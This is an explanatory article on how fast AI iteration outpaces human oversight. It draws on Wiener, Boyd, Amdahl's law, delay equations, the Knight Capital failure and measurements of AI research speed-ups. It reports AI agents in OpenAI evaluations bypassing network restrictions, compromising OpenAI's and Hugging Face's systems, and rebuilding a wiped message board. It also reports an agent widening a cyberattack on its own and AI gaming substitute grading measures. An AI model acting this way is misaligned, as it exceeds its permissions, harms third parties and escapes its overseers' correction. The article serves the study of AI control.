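# Machine-speed iteration in AI systems and when it becomes a control problem

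## Cycle times, adaptation and control

In machine-speed iteration, an automated system repeatedly takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one, too fast for people to follow each step. Trading programs have worked this way for decades. AI agents, which chain together actions towards a goal without a person directing each step, now do so in software development, cyberattacks and other work that used to run at human speed. Speed is often the reason for using these systems, and much of the time it does no harm. It becomes a concern when a fault can do serious damage before the people responsible for the system can notice and correct it.

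The basic measure is cycle time, which is how long a system takes to observe, decide, act and see the result once. A single figure can mislead, though, because most systems run several nested cycles, and one can speed up without the others.

### Three nested cycles

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes control as a loop with three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and reads again. One loop can also act on another. A householder who wakes up cold and changes the thermostat's schedule is also sensing, deciding and intervening, but the intervention is on the thermostat instead of the room.

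An early game-playing machine shows the nesting more fully. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs whose acting cycle consisted of scoring possible moves by weighting factors such as mobility and pieces gained or lost, then playing the move with the highest score. In the adapting cycle, a learning version of the program stopped playing from time to time, used the record of past games to work out which weighting best matched the wins rather than the losses, and resumed play with the new weights. The outermost cycle was the oversight loop, in which people or institutions detect a problem, decide what to do and intervene. Here, the programmer could watch the results, rewrite the program or switch it off.

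Wiener reported that the checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that such machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers, which is a fairly modest claim. The programmer could still turn the machine off, but could no longer foresee its moves or even the weights behind them. The program could also adapt only in limited ways. It could reweight a fixed list of factors but not add to the list, and it stayed clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout the game.

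### Wiener's two time scales

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a May 1960 article in *Science*, he granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might not do so in time. If understanding a machine takes longer than the machine needs to finish its task, criticism of it comes too late to be useful. He compared this to driving a car that may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and react.

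An off switch does not answer this argument. Wiener pointed out that human action is feedback action, which depends as much on information about what is happening as on the power to change it. He compared a lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but the patient cannot stand because he gets no reliable information about their position. An operator with a working switch but no timely information has a similar problem.

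The argument also doesn't depend on the machine being very fast. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Bottling is slow by a computer's standards, but it was faster than the owner's news of the market. Wiener said that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is faster.

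His gravest warning concerned action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to step in before it is complete. In that case, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He argued from principle, and his evidence was mainly a checkers program. An obvious reply is that people do not have to keep pace with a machine if they can set limits in advance that work at its speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes roughly this argument when it says that automated checks and restricted permissions can support human governance without anyone reviewing every action. The reply is good for dangers that somebody has foreseen, but weaker when the machine is also learning, because the designer then has to write limits for behaviour that does not yet exist.

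### Boyd's loop

The other origin of the subject is air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, taught fighter tactics. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, describes conflict as a contest between loops of observation, orientation, decision and action, which military writers shorten to the OODA loop. Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop, so that the situation changes again before the other side has finished responding to the last change. The adversary then works from an outdated picture and reacts too much or too little. Boyd recommended deliberately creating the mismatch that Wiener feared would arise by accident. A machine that outruns its own operators puts them in the position of Boyd's adversary, even though nobody intends it.

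Several people who know Boyd's work well object to the common reading that he recommended haste. Paul Tremblay, a Marine Corps major, argued in his thesis *Shaping and Adapting* that this misreading puts absolute speed and efficiency ahead of relative speed and effectiveness. Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, makes a similar complaint in *Speed versus Quickness* (Slightly East of New), saying that fixating on absolute speed can be misleading because opposing loops interact.

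In his slides, Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant the picture of the world that a person forms from inheritance, culture, past experience and present circumstances. He also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos.

The same applies to oversight, where people can observe a problem quickly but orient to it very slowly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until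 an audit in July. A faster alarm would have done little to shorten that delay, because people had already seen the signs.

### Speed of action and speed of adaptation

Speed of action is how quickly a system carries out a decision under its current rules. Speed of adaptation is how quickly it changes its rules or strategy in response to results. A system can be fast at one and slow at the other.

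A conventional high-frequency trading program reacts in milliseconds or less but barely adapts. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) found that races between traders over the same price difference most commonly last 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The program's strategy stays the same until its programmers study the results and rewrite it, which takes days or longer.

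Agents built on language models have roughly the opposite profile: they are slow to act but can change their plans partway through a job. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) puts the reaction time that high-frequency trading requires at below 0.1 milliseconds, and reports that TradingAgents, a trading system built on language models, takes over 240 seconds for each decision. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) reconstructs an attack from a session log. Working from a single human prompt, the agent judged its first set of targets too few and too hard to exploit, and surveyed ten other families of software. Ordinary good configuration eventually stopped it. An agent can revise its plan this way without retraining or help from a programmer, because the new plan is part of the text that guides its next steps.

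Fixed and adapting systems call for different remedies. If a program's rules are fixed, its owners can test them beforehand and cap the size or number of its orders, and the program will not adapt to get around the cap. A correction to an adapting system may not last. During the OpenAI incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up on it. The agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting.

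However, adaptability can also make a system easier to correct. A user can redirect a coding agent mid-task with a sentence of plain English, and the agent may ask for direction unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, found that the agent paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

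Cycle times range from microseconds to decades. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives an average time for trading races. For software flaws, a campaign against PaperCut, a print-management product, shows the timing of both the vendor and the attacker. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August 2026, and GreyNoise (2026), a security firm, dated the start of the attacker's work to 31 August, four days later. SC Media (2026) reported how soon the first break-in followed. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reported the total number of servers compromised.

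| Activity | Time | Cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between traders on an exchange | Most commonly 5–10 microseconds; average 79 | Acting | Aquilina and colleagues; NBER |
| One turn of a coding agent, from starting work to stopping | Median about 45 seconds; longest 0.1% over 45 minutes | Acting, with some adapting | Anthropic |
| One decision by TradingAgents | Over 240 seconds | Acting | *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* |
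| Developing an exploit with AI (PaperCut) | Just under 4 hours from empty workspace to first victim | Adapting, by the attacker | SC Media |
| Installing a patch (PaperCut) | Attack began 4 days after the fix and still took at least 440 servers | Overseeing | GreyNoise; Ticong |
| Writing rules (Microsoft AI's code of conduct for its models) | 6 weeks for public comment alone | Overseeing | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
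| Understanding a visible warning (OpenAI) | May to July 2026 | Overseeing | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Buying a new weapons system | 20 years or more, in the programmes Boyd criticised | Adapting, by an institution | Editor's introduction to Boyd |

Some of these figures are medians over very large samples and others are single cases, so only their orders of magnitude can be compared. OpenAI took about two months to understand the May traffic, and in that time one agent working without a break could have completed more than 100,000 turns of median length. The military figures show a similar gap between the speed of action and the speed of adaptation, without any AI. Boyd needed less than 40 seconds to win a mock dogfight, while the institution behind him could take two decades to change the aircraft.

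### From fast failure to control problem

Writers on advanced AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, use "the control problem" for the difficulty of making highly capable systems act on human intentions. Where speed is the concern, the term has the narrower meaning of a situation in which those responsible for a system cannot correct it before serious harm occurs. Rosenbacke and colleagues include the same time limit in their definition of control, which is the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Chin and colleagues make a similar point with an engineering example, a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Even with an excellent heater and sound rules, it will fail to keep the room warm because it lacks what they call temporal variety, the ability to respond as often as the surroundings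 change.

There is a control problem when the feedback delay *D*, the time from an event until a correction takes effect, is longer than *H*, the time from the same event until the harm becomes serious. If *D* is shorter, the result is an ordinary failure, which somebody catches and repairs.

Cycle time matters only through *H*, which is roughly the cycle time multiplied by the number of bad cycles it takes to do serious harm. A program that loses a penny on each of a thousand trades a second loses £36,000 in an hour, which a large firm can absorb if it notices within that time. An agent that runs for four minutes and then commits the firm's whole capital to one mistaken order does serious harm in a single slow cycle, so *H* is only four minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* stresses that in markets an executed order settles before any human review.

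Reversibility matters as much as speed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that emergency stops and rollbacks, the traditional tools of oversight, may not work on agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such decisions exists only if someone can prevent or constrain them before they become irreversible.

Most of what agents did in early 2026 seems to have been harmless. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. In Claude Code, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, most often to supply missing context or a correction, which is ordinary failure and repair. The figures cover one company's models, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, and a Claude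 model did the classifying. The irreversible 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample, but an irreversible action need not be serious. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

The OpenAI incident is harder to classify. People did stop it, so it could be classed as a failure that was caught and repaired. But they stopped it after the agents had compromised another company's systems, and anyone who counts that as serious harm has to call it a control problem, however well the clean-up went. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree that always depends on who holds it and at what level. In those terms, OpenAI lost control of particular agents for weeks but kept control of the evaluations as a whole, which it could halt and restart. Hugging Face had no control over the agents at any level.

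## Which steps AI shortens and which stay slow

When a trading program starts losing money, programmers gather the results, diagnose what went wrong, propose a change, build it, test it, get approval and deploy it. The new version produces new results, and the cycle starts again. AI greatly shortens some of these steps and hardly shortens others, so "ten times faster" means little unless you know which step it refers to.

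### From results to deployment

AI can gather results quickly when they already exist as data. A model can read a week of log files in minutes, where a person would look at a sample. It cannot gather results that do not exist yet, so a firm that wants to know how its program copes with a real market panic has to wait for one or settle for a simulation. AI can also speed up diagnosis by comparing many possible causes with the data at once, but if several fit equally well, somebody has to run a new experiment.

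AI speeds up proposing and building the most. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, suggests that agents may soon change science as they have changed coding, by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and discovering better algorithms. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. It also reports that Google's developers and agents together completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year before. Human developers still review the AI's code.

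How much AI shortens testing depends on what counts as passing. A computer can check in seconds whether a program gives the right output, and AI can write the checks too. It takes much longer to find out whether a scientific idea is true or whether a new model design works at full scale. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, distinguishes closed settings, such as games and formal proofs, where a program can check the result, from open ones, where no ready-made test exists.

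Approval is slow because a person or committee takes responsibility for the decision. AI can summarise a change and flag its risky parts, but people still read and decide at their own pace unless the organisation lets a program approve the change. Deployment takes minutes on a company's own servers and much longer on other people's machines, as with the unpatched PaperCut servers.

### Adjusting, searching and retraining

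A coding agent can go through nearly the whole cycle by itself within a single run. It executes the program, reads the error message, guesses the cause, edits the code and tries again. Nobody approves each edit because the user granted permission at the start, and deployment may just mean saving a file. These adjustments are fast, but what the agent has worked out usually disappears when the run ends, unless the agent or its user writes it down where the agent will read it in a later run.

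In an automated search, one program proposes many variants of a design, a scoring program tests each of them, and the best become the starting point for the next batch. Wiener's checkers program did a simple version of this when it looked for the weights that best matched its past wins. Testing takes only as long as the scoring program needs to run, and a search can discard thousands of candidates without a person looking at any of them. People still write the scoring program and decide whether to use the winner. A good score may not mean much. For example, a trading strategy that would have made a fortune on last year's prices may fit only those prices.

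Retraining changes the model itself, so its effects last and reach everyone who uses the new version. For a large model, it is also the slowest of these methods. According to Huxiu, training takes months and needs power and cooling on the scale of gigawatts, while chip deliveries and data-centre construction limit expansion for years. AI can write the training code faster, but the training still has to run on the processors.

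### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. The formula that now bears his name applies to any process in which some steps speed up and others do not:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the steps that speed up, and *s* is how many times faster those steps become.

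Suppose the trading firm's cycle lasts ten days, with six for design and coding and four for testing and approval. If AI makes design and coding ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, the six days shrink to 0.6 and the cycle falls to 4.6 days. In the formula, *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, which gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if design and coding took no time, the cycle would still last four days and the speed-up would be 2.5.

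| Change to the ten-day cycle | New length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design and coding 10 times faster | 4.6 days | 2.2 |
| Design and coding 100 times faster | 4.06 days | just under 2.5 |
| Design and coding 10 times faster, testing and approval halved | 2.6 days | 3.8 |

A further tenfold improvement in coding saves about half a day. Halving the time for testing and approval saves two.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that each cycle does the same work. Real teams overlap the steps. Programmers can start on the next change while the last one is in testing, which raises the number of changes per month, but each fix still takes as long to arrive. The slow steps may also get slower, since reviewers now receive more than twice as many changes. But AI may take over part of the testing, which would raise both *p* and the ceiling.

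Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has used the same reasoning to interpret claims about code output. If programmers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. A company that reports a much larger rise must have saved time elsewhere too, or be writing code it would not have bothered with before. Faster coding lets a team try more product ideas, for instance, but doesn't make a larger share of them good. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

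### Software and science

The early evidence on software came from field experiments with code completion, in which an assistant suggests the next few lines. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, and found that developers with access to the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

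Later tools had much larger effects on coding, but their effects on finished software were far smaller. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub (a site for sharing code) with records of their AI use. It used a matched comparison of developers around the time they adopted a tool, and estimated that coding activity, measured in saved changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the 180% increase came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For agents that work alongside the developer in real time, IT Brew reports an even steeper drop from code to releases, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) and 20% more releases.

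Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At an elasticity of zero, extra AI effort would be useless without matching human effort, so 0.25 means that AI is a rather poor substitute for human effort. They also found that the number of new apps rose moderately in four large app marketplaces, but total usage did not rise.

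Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the bottleneck's size. If the rise in coding activity meant that coding had become 2.8 times faster, a 30% rise in releases would suggest that coding originally took about 36% of the total time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The calculation is crude because developers may save smaller changes more often when they work with an agent, and a release can contain more than it used to.

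Validation may also become the slow step in science. Google DeepMind expects agents to produce many new ideas, and thinks the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate them. Peer review may also need help to keep up. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and a backlog of untested ideas would have one benefit, since scientists could choose the best ones to test.

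### AI research

The same question matters more for AI research, because if AI speeds up that research, better models arrive sooner and can speed it up again. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that the company's AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end, although AI had begun to automate some components, with people still involved. Huxiu reports that by September AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind. That figure measures code changes rather than time, so it can't be used as *p* in Amdahl's formula, where it would imply that research could go up to 11 times faster. Only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning they needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected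 the AI or rewrote core parts themselves.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026), but did not claim that it runs without people. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), AI helps to design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug its successors.

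The two statements may be compatible, because the October report covered Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google launched between 13 October and 18 November, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about the whole series. But four launches in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research. The models differ in how they trade speed against depth, and a company can release several versions of one generation close together without doing several generations of research.

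Progress at Anthropic looks faster. The company's earlier case about the risks of automated research relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR (2026) criticised the survey in May as weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR therefore looked at better data from August to October. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power and AI use.

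METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed measurement so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

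METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. If research followed Amdahl's law, a speed-up of that size would require AI to have shortened steps that once took at least 41% of research time.

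The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. Other ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at only 1.63 times the earlier rate. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where testing is quickest because a program can score the results.

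The company's own figures were close to METR's. In its public report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of that report. Some outside experts had expected much less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

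Further acceleration depends on whether the slow steps stay slow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the following year, and Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Huxiu expects the curve to flatten, because training runs take months, data centres take years and each further improvement needs many more experiments. Amdahl's law cannot settle the disagreement, because it sets a ceiling for a given *p*, and those who predict rapid progress expect *p* to keep rising until AI does nearly everything, including choosing which experiments to run. By Huxiu's figures, 88.1% of engineering changes at Google DeepMind still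 needed substantial human help in September.

### Slow steps as safeguards

In the ten-day cycle, testing and approval give people four days to catch a faulty change before it takes effect, and they limit how quickly faulty changes can accumulate. Suppose serious harm takes five faulty changes in a row, and the firm's auditors need 30 days to notice and correct the drift. With a ten-day cycle, the harm occurs after 50 days, so the auditors can prevent it. If the cycle shortens to 4.6 days, the harm occurs after 23 days, a week before the auditors can correct the drift, and the firm has a control problem even though its auditors work as well as before.

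Outside reviews of AI companies also fall further behind if AI progress speeds up and the reviews take as long as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks brought as much of it as 32 weeks did before.

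A slow step protects people only if someone uses the time to examine the change. A change that sits in a queue for four days and is then approved without review is no safer than one approved immediately. Delay can also do harm when the change is a correction. For example, machines remain open to attack while a security patch waits for approval.

Some slow steps, such as the months that a large training run takes, protect people by accident, and better hardware or methods could shorten them without anyone deciding to give up a safeguard. Huxiu reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed adding a deliberate delay, a compulsory cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a newly trained model to develop the next one. It is part of a five-part plan for legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which Mowshowitz (2026)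 discusses in *AI #197*. If each generation had to wait for the last, the rule would limit a company to about four to six generations a year, however fast AI made everything else.

A safeguard of this kind takes up a larger share of the cycle as the steps around it speed up. Testing and approval take 40% of the original ten-day cycle and 87% of the 4.6-day one. Cutting a day from them used to shorten the cycle by a tenth and now shortens it by more than a fifth. A manager looking for the next improvement will therefore turn to testing and approval. Such a step is usually called a "bottleneck", which already implies that somebody should remove it.

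Automating review is the most attractive way to remove the delay, and it need not make the review weaker. A program that checks every change thoroughly in an hour may be better than a tired reviewer with four days. But the program has to measure what matters. Huxiu warns that when developers let AI grade itself on a substitute measure, it learns to exploit the rules and its real ability can decline.

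## How feedback delay lets a fast system escape correction

A correction takes time to reach the system, however careful the review was. In the meantime the fault continues to cause harm, and conditions may change so much that the correction moves the system in the wrong direction when it arrives.

### The delay equation

Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, describes someone who finds the shower too cold and turns up the hot tap. Nothing happens at first, because the hot water has to travel through the pipes, so the bather turns the tap further. The water then arrives far too hot, the bather turns it down too much, and the cycle repeats. The simplest model of this is

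d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

Here *x* is the error, the number of degrees the water is above or below the right temperature, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast the error is changing. *T* is the feedback delay and *k* is the strength of the correction. If *k* is 0.1 per second, an error of 10 degrees leads to a correction of 1 degree per second. The minus sign means the correction opposes the error, but the correction is based on what the error was *T* seconds ago.

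The outcome depends only on *k* multiplied by *T*. Haskovec (2020) describes the possible outcomes in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, and the table lists the corresponding delays for a correction strength of 0.1 per second.

| *kT* | What the error does | Delay if *k* = 0.1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | Returns smoothly to zero | Up to 3.7 seconds |
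| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | Overshoots, in swings that die away | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds |
| Exactly π/2 | Swings at a constant size | 15.7 seconds |
| Above π/2 | Swings ever more widely | Over 15.7 seconds |

The π/2 comes from the case where the swings neither grow nor shrink. One full swing then lasts exactly four times the delay, as *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives from the same equation, so the correction is a quarter of a swing out of date. When the water cools to the right temperature, the correction is still responding to the hottest moment, so it is at full strength and makes the water too cold.

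The error has to fall from its peak to zero in one delay. In that time the correction rises along a sine curve from zero to its full strength of *k* times the peak, so it averages 2/π of full strength. The error therefore falls by (2/π) × *k* × *T* × the peak, which equals the peak only if *kT* is π/2. If *kT* is any larger, the late correction pushes the error further past zero than its previous peak, and the next correction starts from a larger error.

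With *k* at 0.1 per second and a delay of 10 seconds, *kT* is 1. The temperature overshoots a few times but settles, because each swing is a little less than half the size of the one before. With a delay of 20 seconds, *kT* is 2. Each swing is then about 38% larger than the last, and the error nearly doubles every 75 seconds. A small extra delay can be enough to make the process unstable. *Control Theory Tutorial* plots the same kind of process with a correction strength of 5. The limit there is a delay of 0.31, so the process is stable at 0.25 and unstable at 0.33.

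If the process and its correction both run ten times faster, so that *k* is 1 per second, the longest tolerable delay falls from 15.7 seconds to 1.57. A bather who coped with a 10-second delay before will now make things worse with every turn of the tap, even though their reactions are no worse. Budd also applies the equation to slower processes such as epidemics, where an incubation period of five days to two weeks hides the effect of any new measure.

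A slow overseer can compensate by correcting more gently. With a 20-second delay, any *k* below about 0.079 per second will settle, at the price of a slower return to normal. This works in a shower because the temperature stays where it is when nobody touches the tap. Some errors grow by themselves, like the number of machines that a computer worm has infected. If the error grows at a rate *a*, the equation becomes

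d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

and no choice of *k* brings the error back to zero unless *aT* is less than 1. An error that doubles every seven seconds has an *a* of about 0.1, so its correction has to arrive within about ten seconds. An overseer who takes longer can't succeed by correcting either harder or more gently.

These thresholds are only a guide, because the model omits a lot. Real delays vary, and Haskovec's results show that the pattern of variation matters. If delays follow an exponential distribution, overshooting begins when *k* times the average delay passes 0.25 instead of 0.37, but the swings always die away because part of the correction arrives almost at once. Real corrections also have a maximum strength, and people can anticipate, as an experienced bather does by turning the tap a little and waiting. Above all, people who supervise software rarely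 adjust it in proportion to the error. They usually either leave it running or stop it. Stopping it doesn't cause swings, so the main concern is how much harm the software does before they stop it.

### Harm before intervention

A simpler calculation covers that case:

harm before intervention = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

The three times together make up the feedback delay. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" means existential risk) draws a comparison with a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance covered before the driver reacts. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, however good the brakes are. If a system does harm a hundred times faster, its overseers have to respond a hundred times faster to keep the total harm the same. The formula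 treats the rate of harm as constant, so it understates harm that accelerates.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The fullest account of how SMARS went wrong is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

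In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Two years later it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician who installed the new code missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

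On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete, and it kept sending them because it had no working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

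That is an average of about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do. The account mixed positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell which source was causing the buildup. The monitoring tool fell behind under the heavy volume and did not display the limits. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

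During the search, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused incoming orders to set off Power Peg on those servers as well. The delay equation assumes that a correction is right for the situation of *T* seconds ago, but Knight's correction rested on a mistaken diagnosis and would have been wrong at any moment. Disconnecting SMARS would not have required a diagnosis.

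At Knight, speed made an ordinary human mistake ruinous. The SEC said that automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case can also be read as one of carelessness, since the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. But the average loss was only about $115 per trade, and a clerk who made one such mistaken trade every ten seconds would have lost about $31,000 in 45 minutes.

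An automatic limit would have greatly reduced the loss from the slow decision. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. If trading had stopped there, with losses in the same proportion to positions, Knight would have lost around $140,000, plus any losses from orders already sent.

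Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not review its other controls. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement, its first case under a rule that requires brokers to have controls on their access to the market.

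### "Control algorithm is too slow"

Safety engineers have a category for this kind of failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical industries, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who controls what, and looks for control actions that could be unsafe. An action may be missing when needed, taken unnecessarily, badly timed, or too long or short. The analyst then works out what could cause each unsafe action.

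Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to people who supervise AI. One of their scenarios is titled "Control algorithm is too slow". The "algorithm" is how the human controller chooses what to do, so the analysis places the weakness in the supervision, not in the AI. If events come too fast for people to react to, people have to predict them, and their predictions of a complex AI system may be poor. If the system is also working against them, the outcome may depend on which side observes and decides faster, as in Boyd's account of air combat.

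Knight fits several STPA categories at once. The monitoring tool gave delayed feedback, the staff acted late, and one of their actions was unsafe. Barrett and colleagues expect most cases to combine causes in this way. Their analysis considers human controllers of a system already in operation, but leaves out automated controllers, interacting agents and AI that improves itself. It therefore doesn't test the most obvious remedy, an equally fast controller.

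*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes "detection-to-containment latency" as one of five criteria for judging whether a deployment is safe. This measure would have included Knight's 45 minutes of indecision, but not the hour and a half in which warnings went unread, because it starts at detection.

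### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, thinks a large enough speed gap would defeat any supervisor. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre argues that even if a superintelligence's goals matched people's perfectly, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make this control impossible or meaningless.

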